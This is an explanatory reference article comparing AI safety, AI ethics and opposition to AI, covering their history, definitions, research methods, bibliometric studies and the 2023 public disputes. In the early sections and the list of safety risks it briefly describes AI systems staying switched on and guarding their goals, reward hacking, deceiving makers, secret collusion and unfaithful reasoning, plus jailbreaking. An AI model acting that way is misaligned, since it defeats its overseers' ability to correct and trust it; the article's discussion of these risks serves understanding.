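# How AI safety, AI ethics and opposition to AI development differ

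## What do "AI safety", "AI ethics" and "opposition to AI" mean?

AI safety, AI ethics and opposition to AI development are three responses to the risks and harms of artificial intelligence (AI). AI safety is research and policy work to keep AI systems, especially very capable ones, from causing severe accidents, enabling misuse or escaping human control. AI ethics is research and advocacy on the justice, rights, labour and accountability problems of AI systems, mostly those already in use. Opposition to AI development is any effort to stop people from building or expanding AI, or some specified part of it. Safety and ethics are fields of work, with conferences, funders and job titles. Opposition is a goal that people in either field can share, and any description of it needs to specify what opponents want to stop.

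"AI safety" and "AI ethics" are easy to confuse. When Scott Aaronson, a quantum-computing researcher, took leave from his university in 2022 to work on safety at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, he said that until recently he had thought the two terms were near synonyms. Häggström (2024) retells the story in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* and says the fields differ mostly in emphasis. In his view, safety work concentrates on what happens once AI is powerful enough to compete with humanity for control, and so on existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Ethics work concentrates on present harms, such as biased decisions, deepfakes, lost privacy and the energy that AI systems use.

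Many writers shorten this distinction to "near-term" versus "long-term" issues. Häggström would drop these labels, with good reason. The most respected forecast of 2020 gave a median of about three decades until the decisive breakthrough. By 2024, estimates were often under ten years, and "long-term" is an odd label for something many experts think may happen this decade.

### Where the names came from

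According to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), AI safety and AI ethics became formal fields from the mid-2010s onward, as AI systems came into practical use, though they have earlier roots in technology ethics, the social study of science and safety engineering.

AI safety began as a philosophical argument. The computer scientist Alan Turing thought that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". *Alignment*, a set of lecture slides by Moore and Gottlieb, introduces the subject with this line. Later, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky worked out why a machine might take control. Their reasoning, as Häggström sets it out, starts with the claim that almost any final goal is compatible with high intelligence, so an intelligent machine need not care about people. It adds that almost any final goal gives a machine reason to stay switched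 on, gather resources and protect the goal from tampering. Bostrom's example is a superintelligence (hypothetical AI that outperforms humans at nearly all mental tasks) that destroys humanity without any ill will, because its only goal is to make paperclips.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a machine-learning paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues, treated these concerns as practical problems of preventing accidents. It named five, which can all be illustrated with a cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because its task did not mention vases (negative side effects), or hide dirt because its score counts only visible dirt (reward hacking). Its owner cannot check every action (scalable oversight). It has to learn by trying things without ever putting a wet mop on an electrical socket (safe exploration), and habits that suit an office may be dangerous in a factory (distributional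 shift). *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) links side effects to Bostrom's paperclips, reward hacking to Yudkowsky's scenarios of deceptive machines, and oversight to the supervision of a superintelligence. The field therefore had both speculative and practical terms for the same worries almost from the start.

AI ethics started from systems that companies and hospitals were already using. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, trace it to studies that documented discrimination in face analysis, search engines and health care, where a deployed algorithm referred too few Black patients for care. The field takes a "sociotechnical" view, in which harm comes from how and where people build and use a system, and inspecting the model alone will miss it. Two conferences for this work began in 2018. They are the Association for Computing Machinery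 (ACM) Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) and the Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES), which the ACM runs with AAAI, a scientific society for AI.

AI ethics and AI safety do not appear to have been rival camps at the first AIES, in New Orleans. AIES's *Program Guide* (2018) lists the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and the Future of Life Institute, a think tank on the dangers of technology, among the sponsors. The organisers opened with a public panel on "the advent and consequences of superhuman intelligence", according to the programme page, AIES's *Panels*. The announcement, AIES's *AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society*, mentioned value alignment in the same sentence as data bias, regulation and workforce displacement.

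Worry about machines displacing workers is far older than AI. From 1811, English textile workers who called themselves Luddites smashed stocking frames and shearing machinery, mostly where employers used them to cut wages or to make cheap goods with untrained workers. In 1812 Parliament made frame-breaking a capital crime. The Luddites were selective, and often spared the frames of masters who paid the customary price. Automation revived the argument in the twentieth century. At the first AIES, the economist Richard Freeman gave a talk whose title, as listed in the dblp bibliography's *AIES 2018*, includes the words "Automation Fear Redux". Present-day opposition to AI has no founding paper and no conference of its own. Some of it continues this labour tradition, some comes from AI safety, and some comes from local disputes over land and electricity.

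### How "safety" and "alignment" traded places

The meaning of "AI safety" has shifted over time. David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher and a founding research director of the British government's AI institute (AISI), gives a participant's account in *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*. In his view, people who feared that AI might cause human extinction took up the phrase around 2015 and tried to make their concern respectable by broadening the term to include problems such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing. This partly worked, but the broader meaning later became a nuisance. Yarin Gal, Krueger's fellow research director at AISI, called himself an AI safety researcher but not an "AI existential safety" researcher. The longer phrase had become popular because others wanted to counter the dilution of "AI safety".

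People in the same community used "alignment" for the narrower problem of keeping a superintelligent system from pursuing goals at odds with its makers' or humanity's. Krueger noted in his 2021 doctoral thesis that "alignment" had become the more popular term and the one more specific to existential risk. Since then, the connotations have swapped. A researcher recently told Krueger that they were doing "just" alignment, "not that crazy safety stuff". Krueger thinks the same person might have said the opposite five years earlier.

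The sequel, *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, explains the swap using GPT-3, the model that preceded ChatGPT. GPT-3 had learned only to predict the next word of text from the internet, and it did not follow instructions. To get a translation, a user gave it a list of English fruit names with their French equivalents, ending with "Apple", and the model supplied "Pomme". GPT-3 could already translate, and alignment techniques turned that ability into a product that responds to a plain request. Very quickly, a problem that most AI researchers had thought silly became central to their business, and "alignment" came to mean getting language models to do what people want. The Gradient's *The Artificiality of Alignment* complained in 2023 that the work had become "building a product that people will pay for".

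Alignment in that everyday sense falls well short of safety. A system can behave as intended in every test without anyone being able to verify that it will continue to do so. Krueger calls this the assurance problem and considers it possibly harder than alignment itself. A system can also serve the intentions of the wrong people, such as a company that cares only about profit or a group planning a coup. Krueger therefore interprets a developer's claim that a model is aligned as meaning that it *seems* aligned to the developer.

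Krueger's account is one man's recollection, although the thesis is a record from the time. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) collected definitions from papers, institutes and websites and found three ideas in use, a picture compatible with Krueger's. On the Safety Conception, the field includes any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI, including work on bias or privacy. On the Catastrophic Conception, it deals only or mainly with catastrophes from future systems. On the Engineering Conception, it is a branch of safety engineering, identified by methods such as hazard identification and risk analysis. Many researchers would say they accept the Safety Conception but then use the Catastrophic Conception to classify people. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also hold that the catastrophic meaning is as old as the phrase. If they are right, the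 broadening of 2015 added a new meaning while the narrow one stayed in use, which would explain why the narrow sense could return so easily.

They argue that the broad conception is better because it unites the work people already recognise as safety research and would lead to less harm. They say it still excludes questions about power and legitimacy, transparency valued for its own sake, and justice for people already harmed, because these do not reduce to preventing harm. They are right, but AI ethicists spend much of their time on those questions, so even a very broad definition of safety would not cover all of AI ethics.

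Many groups claim the phrase "AI safety", which *AI Safety* (2024) says sounds like a "no-brainer" because everyone would like AI to be safe. Snoswell (2023), in *What is ‘AI alignment’?*, listed bias, misuse and labour exploitation as "concrete AI safety issues" and criticised Silicon Valley for overlooking them. Silva and Oduro counted papers at ten conferences and found that safety had overtaken ethics by 2025. They argue that the word "safety" now determines whose injuries count as catastrophe and whose count merely as bias. Krueger says the Trump administration and technology interests tied "AI safety" to "wokeness" in order to dismiss fears about unemployment, killer robots and extinction. Some of the work then took the name "AI security". *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) reserves "safety" for unintended harm that arises without an attacker, so by its definitions the new name also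 changes the subject.

### Accelerationism and "AI as normal technology"

Safety, ethics and opposition all take part of their shape from two views that reject some or all of their premises.

Accelerationism is the view that people should develop AI as fast as possible with few restrictions. Its best-known statement is the "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", which the investor Marc Andreessen published in October 2023. By then, according to 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead*, technology executives and anonymous posters were already spreading the idea as "effective accelerationism", or e/acc. Andreessen writes in the manifesto that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" (Fortune, 2023), and he counts deaths that a blocked AI could have prevented as a form of murder. He also complains of centuries of "howling from Communists and Luddites" (quoted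 in Naked Capitalism's *Why Are Our Tech Overlords Who Promise Utopia So Eager to Build a Police State*, 2025). The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* names the accelerationists' chief adversaries as AI safety and effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to do the most good. Yet Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* observes that effective altruists who want slower development still push for development. Krueger jokes that historians will despair of a period in which the ethicists mistook the safety people for accelerationists, the accelerationists mistook them for ethicists, and the safety people wanted to be friends with both.

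"AI as normal technology" is a position that two Princeton computer scientists set out in April 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, compare AI to electricity and the internet, and reject the picture of it as a separate and potentially superintelligent species. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* restates their core argument that benefits and risks arrive when people deploy AI, not when developers build it. Because institutions also change slowly, society has many points at which to intervene and need not worry so much about the speed of development. They deny being sceptics about AI, and they expect slow effects even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, so an impressive new model does not by itself refute them. Their argument gives little support to having no rules at all, and a review in the legal journal Jotwell notes that it does not extend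 to laws against present harms such as deepfakes or displaced labour. The view still frames the debate in 2026, and Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, treats "is artificial intelligence normal?" as the fundamental question.

### Four questions

The meanings of these names change and overlap, so it helps to ask what a given person wants. The following questions are this reference's own, and no field or campaign uses them as a set.

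1. Which harm matters most?
2. Which technology is the target?
3. What remedy does the person seek?
4. What would make building acceptable?

The harm may be extinction, a large cyberattack, a rejected job application or a higher electricity bill. The target may be all AI, generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code), artificial general intelligence or AGI (AI that matches humans across most mental tasks, though definitions vary), superintelligence, or the data centres that house the chips. The size of the feared harm does not determine the rest of the answers, including the target. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, dismisses existential risk as a ghost story, yet according to Fortune (2023) she sees no positive use for generative AI. Many people who fear extinction object only to the training of a few of the most powerful models. The target can also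 be a particular use of AI. Access Now's *Joint statement on AI in warfare* calls on companies and states to stop supplying AI for the military "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it, and asks for safeguards on the other systems they provide.

Remedies fall into two groups, shaping and halting. Shaping means trying to change how people build, use or govern AI while accepting that they will build it. Halting means trying to stop a specified kind of development through a pause or a ban. A pause has a stated date or condition for resuming, while a ban either has no planned end or can be ended only by a later political decision. Refusal, the decision not to build, buy or use AI oneself, can accompany either approach.

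Asking when it would be acceptable to build AI tends to expose disagreements that the other questions leave hidden. Two people can sign the same demand for a pause without realizing that one is waiting for a technical result and the other for a public vote. The technical condition is also hard to state. In the sequel, Krueger asks how aligned is aligned enough, and answers that nobody knows.

Four invented people show the questions at work.

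| | Harm | Target | Remedy | Building is acceptable if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability researcher at an AI laboratory | A capable system deceives its makers | The most powerful models, her employer's included | Shaping: tools to inspect a model's internals | Inspection would reveal hidden aims, and finds none |
| Auditor of hiring software | Unfair rejection of applicants | One class of product already on sale | Shaping: tests, disclosure, repair or withdrawal | Results hold up across groups and applicants can contest them |
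| Campaigner for a pause on frontier training | Extinction or loss of control | Training runs above a set level of capability | Halting: a pause | Outside experts can show that the next system is controllable |
| Resident fighting a data centre | Noise, water use, power costs | One building on one site | Halting: a refused permit | The developer moves it, shrinks it or supplies its own power |

Interpretability researchers examine the computations inside a model to try to understand how it turns inputs into outputs, because good behaviour in tests proves little if the model might be deceiving the testers. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) places most interpretability methods on the safety side only. But Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that some kinds of algorithmic discrimination also depend on how a system reaches a decision, so these methods could one day help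 auditors too.

Most people who hold the Catastrophic Conception would class the auditor's work as AI ethics. On the Safety Conception it is AI safety, since her tests may protect future applicants from harm. The applicants whom the software has already turned away want redress from her, and no definition of safety covers that part of her work. If she concludes that no software should rank job seekers at all, she favors a ban and so opposes the development of one kind of AI, even though her job, her employer and the harm she cares about stay the same.

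The campaigner's demand resembles the one in the open letter of March 2023, which called on laboratories to pause "for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. This narrow demand did not cover a hospital's scan reader, a translation app or GPT-4 itself. A pause can end after a set time or only when a safety condition is met, so a campaigner who wants six months of preparation will disagree, when the six months are up, with one who wants proof of control.

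The resident who opposes a data centre may use a chatbot every day. She might fight a warehouse just as hard if it brought the same lorries and hum, in which case her objection has little to do with AI. An accelerationist would still consider her an obstacle, and he would be right as far as the supply of computing power is concerned.

One person can also fit several rows. The researcher may sign the campaigner's letter and live next to the resident. Häggström aspired for more than a decade to work in both safety and ethics, and in 2024 he described a growing feeling in the safety community that alignment research was no longer enough and that it might be necessary to "pull the brakes" on capabilities. Coalitions also mix answers. Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) reported a March 2026 declaration with left-wing, right-wing and religious backers.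 The declaration combined a ban on legal personhood for AI with labels on AI-generated content and criminal liability for executives.

People with opposed forecasts can still agree on remedies. In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, with three people who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and soon surpass humans. The two teams disagree about whether AI will transform the world within a decade, but they agreed that alignment remains unsolved, that independent auditors should regularly test the most advanced systems, and that current AI should have no autonomous control over critical systems such as nuclear weapons.

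## How do AI safety and AI ethics differ as research?

Researchers in both fields study explainability, the effort to give people a usable account of why an AI system produced a given output. Two studies show that researchers in each field mean rather different things by the term.

*Towards User Guided Actionable Recourse* (Yetukuri, Hardy and Liu, AIES 2023) is about recourse, a rejected person's ability to get a different decision. In this research, an explanation is for the person affected by the decision, and it fails if she cannot act on it. If a bank's software turns down a loan application, for example, telling the applicant that her age counted against her is of little use, because she cannot change it. Researchers on recourse look for changes she could make that would get the loan approved, and in this paper the applicant's own preferences guide the search.

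Safety researchers train small classifiers, called probes, to read a language model's internal activity and pick out the statements that the model represents as true. A reliable probe would work somewhat like a lie detector. According to *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, by Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, Levinstein and Herrmann found that such probes may be picking up something else, such as whether a sentence contains a negation. This kind of explanation is for a researcher or engineer who has to decide whether to trust the model.

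If the two groups swapped systems, they would probably still ask the same kinds of questions. A safety researcher studying the loan software would ask whether its stated reason for a decision was the actual cause. An ethics researcher studying the language model would ask who can see the probe's results, and whether someone harmed by a false statement could use them.

Both groups can also make the mistake of assuming that explanations help. *Studying People to Study AI* notes that researchers built the field of explainable AI on the premise that transparency improves people's work with machines. Later experiments found that explanations can make people rely on a system too much and make worse decisions.

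### Problems, methods and remedies

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller trace many of the differences between the two fields to how researchers diagnose failures. Safety researchers often attribute a failure to a wrongly specified objective. Ethics researchers, who take a sociotechnical view, look for the cause in the social arrangements around the system, which repeat old inequities at scale.

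The remedies researchers propose depend largely on what they think the problem is. Safety researchers who think a system has the wrong objective propose better training rewards, monitoring and limits on what the system can do. Correct code won't fix an unjust hiring process, so ethics researchers propose designing systems with the people affected, outside audits, legal liability and regulation. Engineers often object that calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" are too loose to build into a model. A common complaint about safety research is that a good score on a safety benchmark can take the place of a judgement about values that nobody has made, which critics call "safetywashing".

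AI safety and AI ethics researchers study many of the same subjects but ask different questions about them. The table draws on the overlaps that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe.

| Shared subject | Typical question in AI ethics | Typical question in AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations | Can the person affected understand the decision and act on it? | Can developers understand, monitor and control the model? |
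| Benchmarks | Do the tests capture fairness and equitable outcomes? | Do the tests reveal weak performance, misuse or uncontrollable capabilities? |
| Training data | Did developers use copyrighted, illegal or abusive material? | What does the data do to capabilities, memorisation and generalisation? |
| Changing conditions | Does the system stay fair when the data change? | Does the system keep working when the data change? |
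| Models anyone can download | Who is accountable for what they do? | Who might misuse them? |

Safety researchers also rely heavily on red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Ethics researchers audit systems in use and more often work directly with the people affected. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found these participatory methods almost entirely absent from safety papers. Attempts to imagine the world after AGI appear only in safety papers.

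For *Studying People to Study AI*, Jessica Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers and interviewed 17 about research with human participants. Those with a technical background valued this kind of research less and collaborated across disciplines less often. People do take part in technical safety work, for instance by rating a chatbot's answers during training, but their ratings are used to train the model, and nobody studies the raters. Some technical researchers were unhappy with their field's habits. One interviewee said, "People have this obsession with a single metric." The interviewees had volunteered, and most had experience with human research or something close to it, so the wider field may care less about the problem than they do.

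Publication venues reinforce these habits. Ethics has the AAAI Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES) and FAccT, whose reviewers expect social questions. The AIES *Call for Papers* for October 2026 describes AI systems as infrastructure that shapes governance, labour, knowledge production and social relations. No peer-reviewed conference is devoted exclusively to safety. Safety researchers publish at general machine-learning conferences and on laboratory websites, and they often circulate new results first as preprints and blog posts. Their work can therefore influence other researchers before peer review, whereas ethics papers usually have to persuade reviewers from several disciplines.

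### What 3,555 papers are about

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared AI safety and AI ethics research using papers they had retrieved by July 2025. The 1,775 ethics papers are the complete proceedings of AIES and FAccT since 2018. The 1,780 safety papers come from an existing collection of peer-reviewed work, which they extended with papers and preprints from 35 laboratories and individual researchers.

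The researchers drew up 60 detailed categories of risk for ethics and 56 for safety, along with similar lists of remedies. One researcher then labelled every paper from its title and abstract, giving each up to three categories. This researcher went through the papers twice, first using only the categories for the paper's own field and then using the combined list, so that an ethics paper could also be labelled with a safety risk.

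Some risks appear almost only in ethics papers:

- automated decisions that people cannot contest or change
- data collection without consent
- software that manages and watches workers
- the unequal effects of AI on the climate and environment
- systems that people perceive as fairer or less fair than they are.

Others appear almost only in safety papers:

- agents that try dangerous actions while learning
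- tampering with the signal that rewards an agent
- trained models that develop objectives of their own (mesa-optimisation)
- AI systems that improve themselves repeatedly
- secret cooperation among several AI systems
- models whose written reasoning does not match how they reached the answer.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh single out seven shared risks: opaque models, badly specified requirements, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance, undocumented data, shifts in the data and malicious use. Ethics researchers now write about poisoned training data and jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions.

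Neither field's public image fits the label counts very well. Across both corpora, bias in automated decisions received 843 labels, compared with 15 for job loss and wage polarisation and 14 for the energy use and carbon footprint of AI. Poor modelling choices were the most common safety category, with 282 labels, while recursive self-improvement had 37 and help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons had 21. Much of AI safety research concerns ordinary unreliability, which might surprise someone who knows the field only from warnings about extinction.

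The choice of papers determines part of this map. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's mathematical account of mechanistic interpretability, a typical safety subject, counts as ethics because they presented it at AIES. It is then used as evidence that the fields overlap. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh excluded "sociotechnical AI safety", an approach that brings social science into safety research, because they found its meaning unclear. They call it a natural candidate for bridging the fields, so leaving it out probably makes the gap look wider.

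A single reader of titles and abstracts will also miss some topics. A safety paper with two pages on discrimination near the end may not mention it in the abstract. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that nobody checked these labels against a second person's judgement. Their corpus may also leave out arguments researchers make on forums such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where much of the safety community debates its priorities.

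### Confrontation, disengagement, coexistence and bridging

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also asked how researchers in each field treat the other, and they distinguish four modes.

*Radical confrontation* means actively trying to discredit the other side. It can bring out real disagreements about evidence and about who counts as a serious researcher, but it can also turn into accusations of bad faith. *Disengagement* means refusing to engage with the dispute. This lets people get on with their work and may protect their funding from political quarrels, but it leaves caricatures of the other side uncorrected.

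In *compartmentalised coexistence*, safety and ethics researchers share a conference or committee but divide the work so cleanly that nobody discusses how the parts fit together. This helps a coalition appear united to regulators. In *critical bridging*, they work on a shared problem and state openly where they still disagree.

To count the modes, they had a language model, GPT-6 Luna, read each paper and give it two scores from 1 to 4. One score measured how seriously the paper engages with the other field's positions. The other measured how far it joins the two fields' concerns in one framework. Scores of 3 and 4 counted as high.

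| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 |
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 95.4% of the total |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 72 |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 |

Of the 32 confrontational papers, 26 come from ethics. Ethics papers are more than four times as likely as safety papers to be confrontational, but only about 1.5% of ethics papers are. Some of these argue that fears of losing control presuppose abilities that deployed systems often lack, or that attention to future threats hides harm already done. Of the 59 bridging papers, 38 come from safety. The two fields quarrelled publicly in 2023, but very little of that quarrel appears in their research papers.

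Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as deliberate, but the 95.4% they class as disengaged includes any paper that scores low on both scales. Someone designing a better method for detecting unusual inputs may have no reason to discuss hiring bias, and leaving it out is not evidence of a refusal. About 75% of ethics papers and 60% of safety papers never refer to the other field. "No visible engagement" would be a fairer name for most of the papers in that group.

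The scoring is also uncertain. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 papers themselves, including all 172 that the model had first placed in one of the three rarer modes. On Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, their initial agreement with the model was modest, at 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. They then read the model's explanation wherever they disagreed with it and changed their own score when they found the explanation persuasive. Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62. This may have improved the scores, but the higher figures no longer measure independent agreement.

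They checked only 100 of the roughly 3,370 papers that the model classified as disengaged. If the model misclassified just 2% of the 3,370, about 67 papers would belong in other groups, which is more than all the bridging papers they found. An error of that size could change the exact ranking of the rarer modes, but open engagement would probably still be rare.

When AI safety and AI ethics researchers engage with each other's work, they mostly discuss values. In bridging papers, they apply safety methods, such as training a model to predict which answers people prefer, to the ethical question of whose preferences should count. In confrontational papers, they challenge this approach and doubt that anyone can combine conflicting values into one target. About a fifth of the disengaged papers address technical robustness, but none of the bridging or confrontational papers do.

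That is a pity, because the two fields' safeguards can interfere with each other. Weidinger and colleagues noted in 2021 that methods for reducing toxic speech in language models had biased the models' predictions against marginalised groups. Ghazi and colleagues proved that making a learning system both robust and private is harder than achieving either property alone. An engineer who adds one safeguard at a time, each from a different literature, could easily miss these conflicts. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend systematically studying such conflicts and who they harm. This seems the most immediately useful of their suggestions for joint work.

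### Who writes with whom

Unlike Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, who had studied research topics, Roytburg and Miller studied the people doing the research. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, kept those that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, and used a language model to remove papers mainly about something else. This left 6,442 papers.

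Roytburg and Miller classified a paper as pure safety if it had only safety keywords and as pure ethics if it had only ethics keywords. This gave 2,874 safety papers, 2,959 ethics papers and 609 mixed ones. They scored each author in the same way, using the keywords from all of that author's papers, then built a network linking people who had written papers together. They left out anyone with only one paper.

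Homophily is the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves. Roytburg and Miller measure it as the share of links that join two authors from the same field, which they put at 83.1%. The right comparison is with random mixing, because even researchers who ignored field entirely would often end up with a partner from their own.

Among authors with at least two papers, 1,233 were pure safety authors and 1,003 were pure ethics authors. If *p* is the safety authors' share of the two groups combined, a random pair from them is two safety authors with probability *p*² and two ethics authors with probability (1 − *p*)².

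*p* = 1,233 ÷ (1,233 + 1,003) ≈ 0.551

*p*² + (1 − *p*)² ≈ 0.304 + 0.201 ≈ 0.505

If researchers chose collaborators at random, about 50.5% of collaborations would be within one field. The reported 83.1% is about two-thirds of the way from that figure to complete separation, which would be 100%. This is a strong divide, but much weaker than 83.1% would suggest if the baseline were zero.

Of the links that involve a safety author, 73.5% stay within safety, and for ethics the share is 68.2%. Both shares are lower than the overall 83.1% because every cross-field link counts against both fields separately but only once in the total. The two shares reproduce the 83.1% exactly, provided that the calculation has only two groups.

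But 51% of the authors in this network with two or more papers (2,328 of 4,564) are mixed, meaning neither pure safety nor pure ethics. Roytburg and Miller do not explain how a two-group calculation deals with them. Under their stated rule, a pure safety author and a pure ethics author could never have written a paper together, because it would have to contain only safety keywords and also only ethics keywords. Yet nearly 17% of the links cross between the fields, so they must have sorted people by some looser rule.

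A deeper problem is that the labels come from the same papers that create the links. Two co-authors share at least one paper, and its keywords push both of them towards the same label. Roytburg and Miller tested the 83.1% by shuffling labels at random among the authors, and the real network was clearly more divided than the shuffled ones. But shuffling separates authors' labels from their papers, so the shuffled networks lack this built-in resemblance and the comparison cannot correct for it. Some of the gap between 50.5% and 83.1% is therefore an artefact, and nobody has measured how much.

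The keywords can misclassify both safety and ethics researchers. "Explainability" is on the safety list and "transparency" is on the ethics list, so someone who studies only loan decisions could count as mixed even if she has had no contact with safety researchers.

In Roytburg and Miller's network, a few prolific people connect almost everyone, whatever their field, which weakens the claim about bridges between safety and ethics. According to the abstract, 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the fields, but the figures in the body are for authors. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the field labels, the figure was still 86.4%, so the divide adds less than two percentage points.

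Roytburg and Miller also counted how many pairs of authors are linked by a chain of at most five co-authorships. Such chains link 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% when authors are randomly labelled as safety or ethics. But they link only 15.0% of pairs within ethics, so ethics researchers are slightly less connected to one another than to safety researchers. When chains can have up to seven co-authorships, the gap between cross-field pairs and the average for pairs within a field is no longer statistically significant. There is some distance between the communities, but they are not isolated groups linked by only a few researchers.

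One clear advantage of the keyword method over selection by venue is that it finds ethics research outside ethics conferences. Only 1,349 of the 6,442 papers come from AIES and FAccT. Even if all of those were pure ethics, at least 1,610 of the 2,959 pure ethics papers, more than half, appeared at other conferences, where Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did not look for them. Many of these ethics researchers already publish at the same conferences as safety researchers.

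### Can topics converge while the people stay apart?

Safety and ethics researchers can move towards the same topics while continuing to write with the same colleagues. For example, a safety researcher can take up fairness after reading about it, without ever writing with someone from FAccT.

Roytburg and Miller's data provide slight evidence of this. In their second network, which links papers that share an author, homophily falls from 83.1% to 71.2%. They infer that a few authors who publish in both fields make the literature look more integrated than the community that produces it.

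It is harder to establish whether the topics are converging. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared the language of the two corpora year by year, using numerical representations of each text's meaning, but they report no trend in the main text of their paper. Several of the people Bo and colleagues interviewed said that research aims in both fields are shifting from theoretical problems to how AI systems and people interact. Safety research has also widened to include governance and the study of whole systems in use.

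A rise in textual similarity would not necessarily mean that the two fields were in closer contact. Once researchers in both fields write mostly about language models, their abstracts will share vocabulary even if their questions do not change. Researchers can also reinvent each other's ideas under new names without citing them, a danger that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh associate with coexistence. Citations and new co-authorships across the fields would be better evidence of contact than shared words.

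The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) is trying to create that contact. Its annual conference brings together academics, companies, non-profits and government, including a substantial group of technical safety researchers, which ethics venues lack. Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap!* appeared in July 2026 in the proceedings of the second conference, published by AAAI Press. Roytburg and Miller praise the association but observe that its call for papers still tends to put safety and ethics in separate tracks. By Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's definitions, a conference organised this way may produce coexistence but little bridging.

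Roytburg and Miller would go further. They propose workshops that require technical and social scientists to write together, review panels drawn from both fields, and shared benchmarks. A single benchmark might test whether a model resists jailbreaking and whether it treats different groups fairly, so that its developers could not improve one by quietly making the other worse.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh are more cautious about merging the communities. They argue for connecting the problems that the two fields study, but leave open whether the researchers or their philosophies should come together, since separate groups can pursue lines of inquiry that a forced merger would weaken. They also ask what should happen when safety and ethics researchers propose incompatible remedies. So far they offer no mechanism for choosing between them, only the advice to separate disputes about facts from conflicts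 over values.

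## Why did AI ethics and AI safety quarrel, and does one concern crowd out the other?

People in AI ethics and AI safety rarely confront each other openly in research papers. They quarrelled in open letters, interviews and social media posts, mostly in 2023, although some of the resentment was older and began with a company.

In December 2020 Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who co-led Google's ethical AI team, left the company after managers objected to a paper she had written with colleagues inside and outside Google. Gebru says Google fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", which Gebru wrote with the linguist Emily Bender and others, came out in 2021. It warned that ever larger language models use a great deal of energy and absorb the prejudices of the internet. It also warned that readers will imagine a mind behind a model's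 words, even though the model strings them together by probability, like a parrot. Google dismissed another author, Margaret Mitchell, early in 2021. The news article *Ethicists fire back at AI pause letter* (2023) says Gebru, Mitchell, Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major were all pushed out of Google, but Bender and McMillan-Major were at the University of Washington.

*Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) lists the grievances of both camps, and one of them closely matches Gebru's case. Ethicists complained that companies had punished people for raising concerns about algorithmic harm, and that the same companies often went on to invest in AI safety, or at least pay lip service to it. By 2023, warning about language models had become respectable, but other people were getting the attention for it.

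### The letters of 2023

The public quarrel started in March 2023 with the Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its signatories wanted a six-month pause to start "immediately" because they believed nobody was planning carefully enough for systems more powerful than GPT-4. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) denied that the organisers wanted "a pause or ban on all AI research and development". More than 30,000 people had signed by September, according to the institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023).

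The organisers had cited "Stochastic Parrots" in support, which displeased the researchers who wrote it. One of them, Mitchell, objected that nobody could tell what counted as more powerful than GPT-4, and that the letter's priorities suited the institute's supporters. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," she said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. The best-known supporter was Elon Musk. His foundation gave the institute about €3.5 million in 2021, more than any other listed donor, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*.

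On 31 March the four authors published a joint reply through DAIR (2023), the research institute that Gebru founded after leaving Google. They listed harms that the pause letter had left out, including "worker exploitation and massive data theft", the rapid spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power among a few people. They called for "regulation that enforces transparency", so that people would always know when they were looking at synthetic media and companies would have to "document and disclose the training data and model architectures". They also wanted companies to be accountable for what their products generate. And they wanted a say for the people most affected, such as migrants facing automated border controls, artists whose work companies had taken, and workers traumatised by filtering the output of generative systems.

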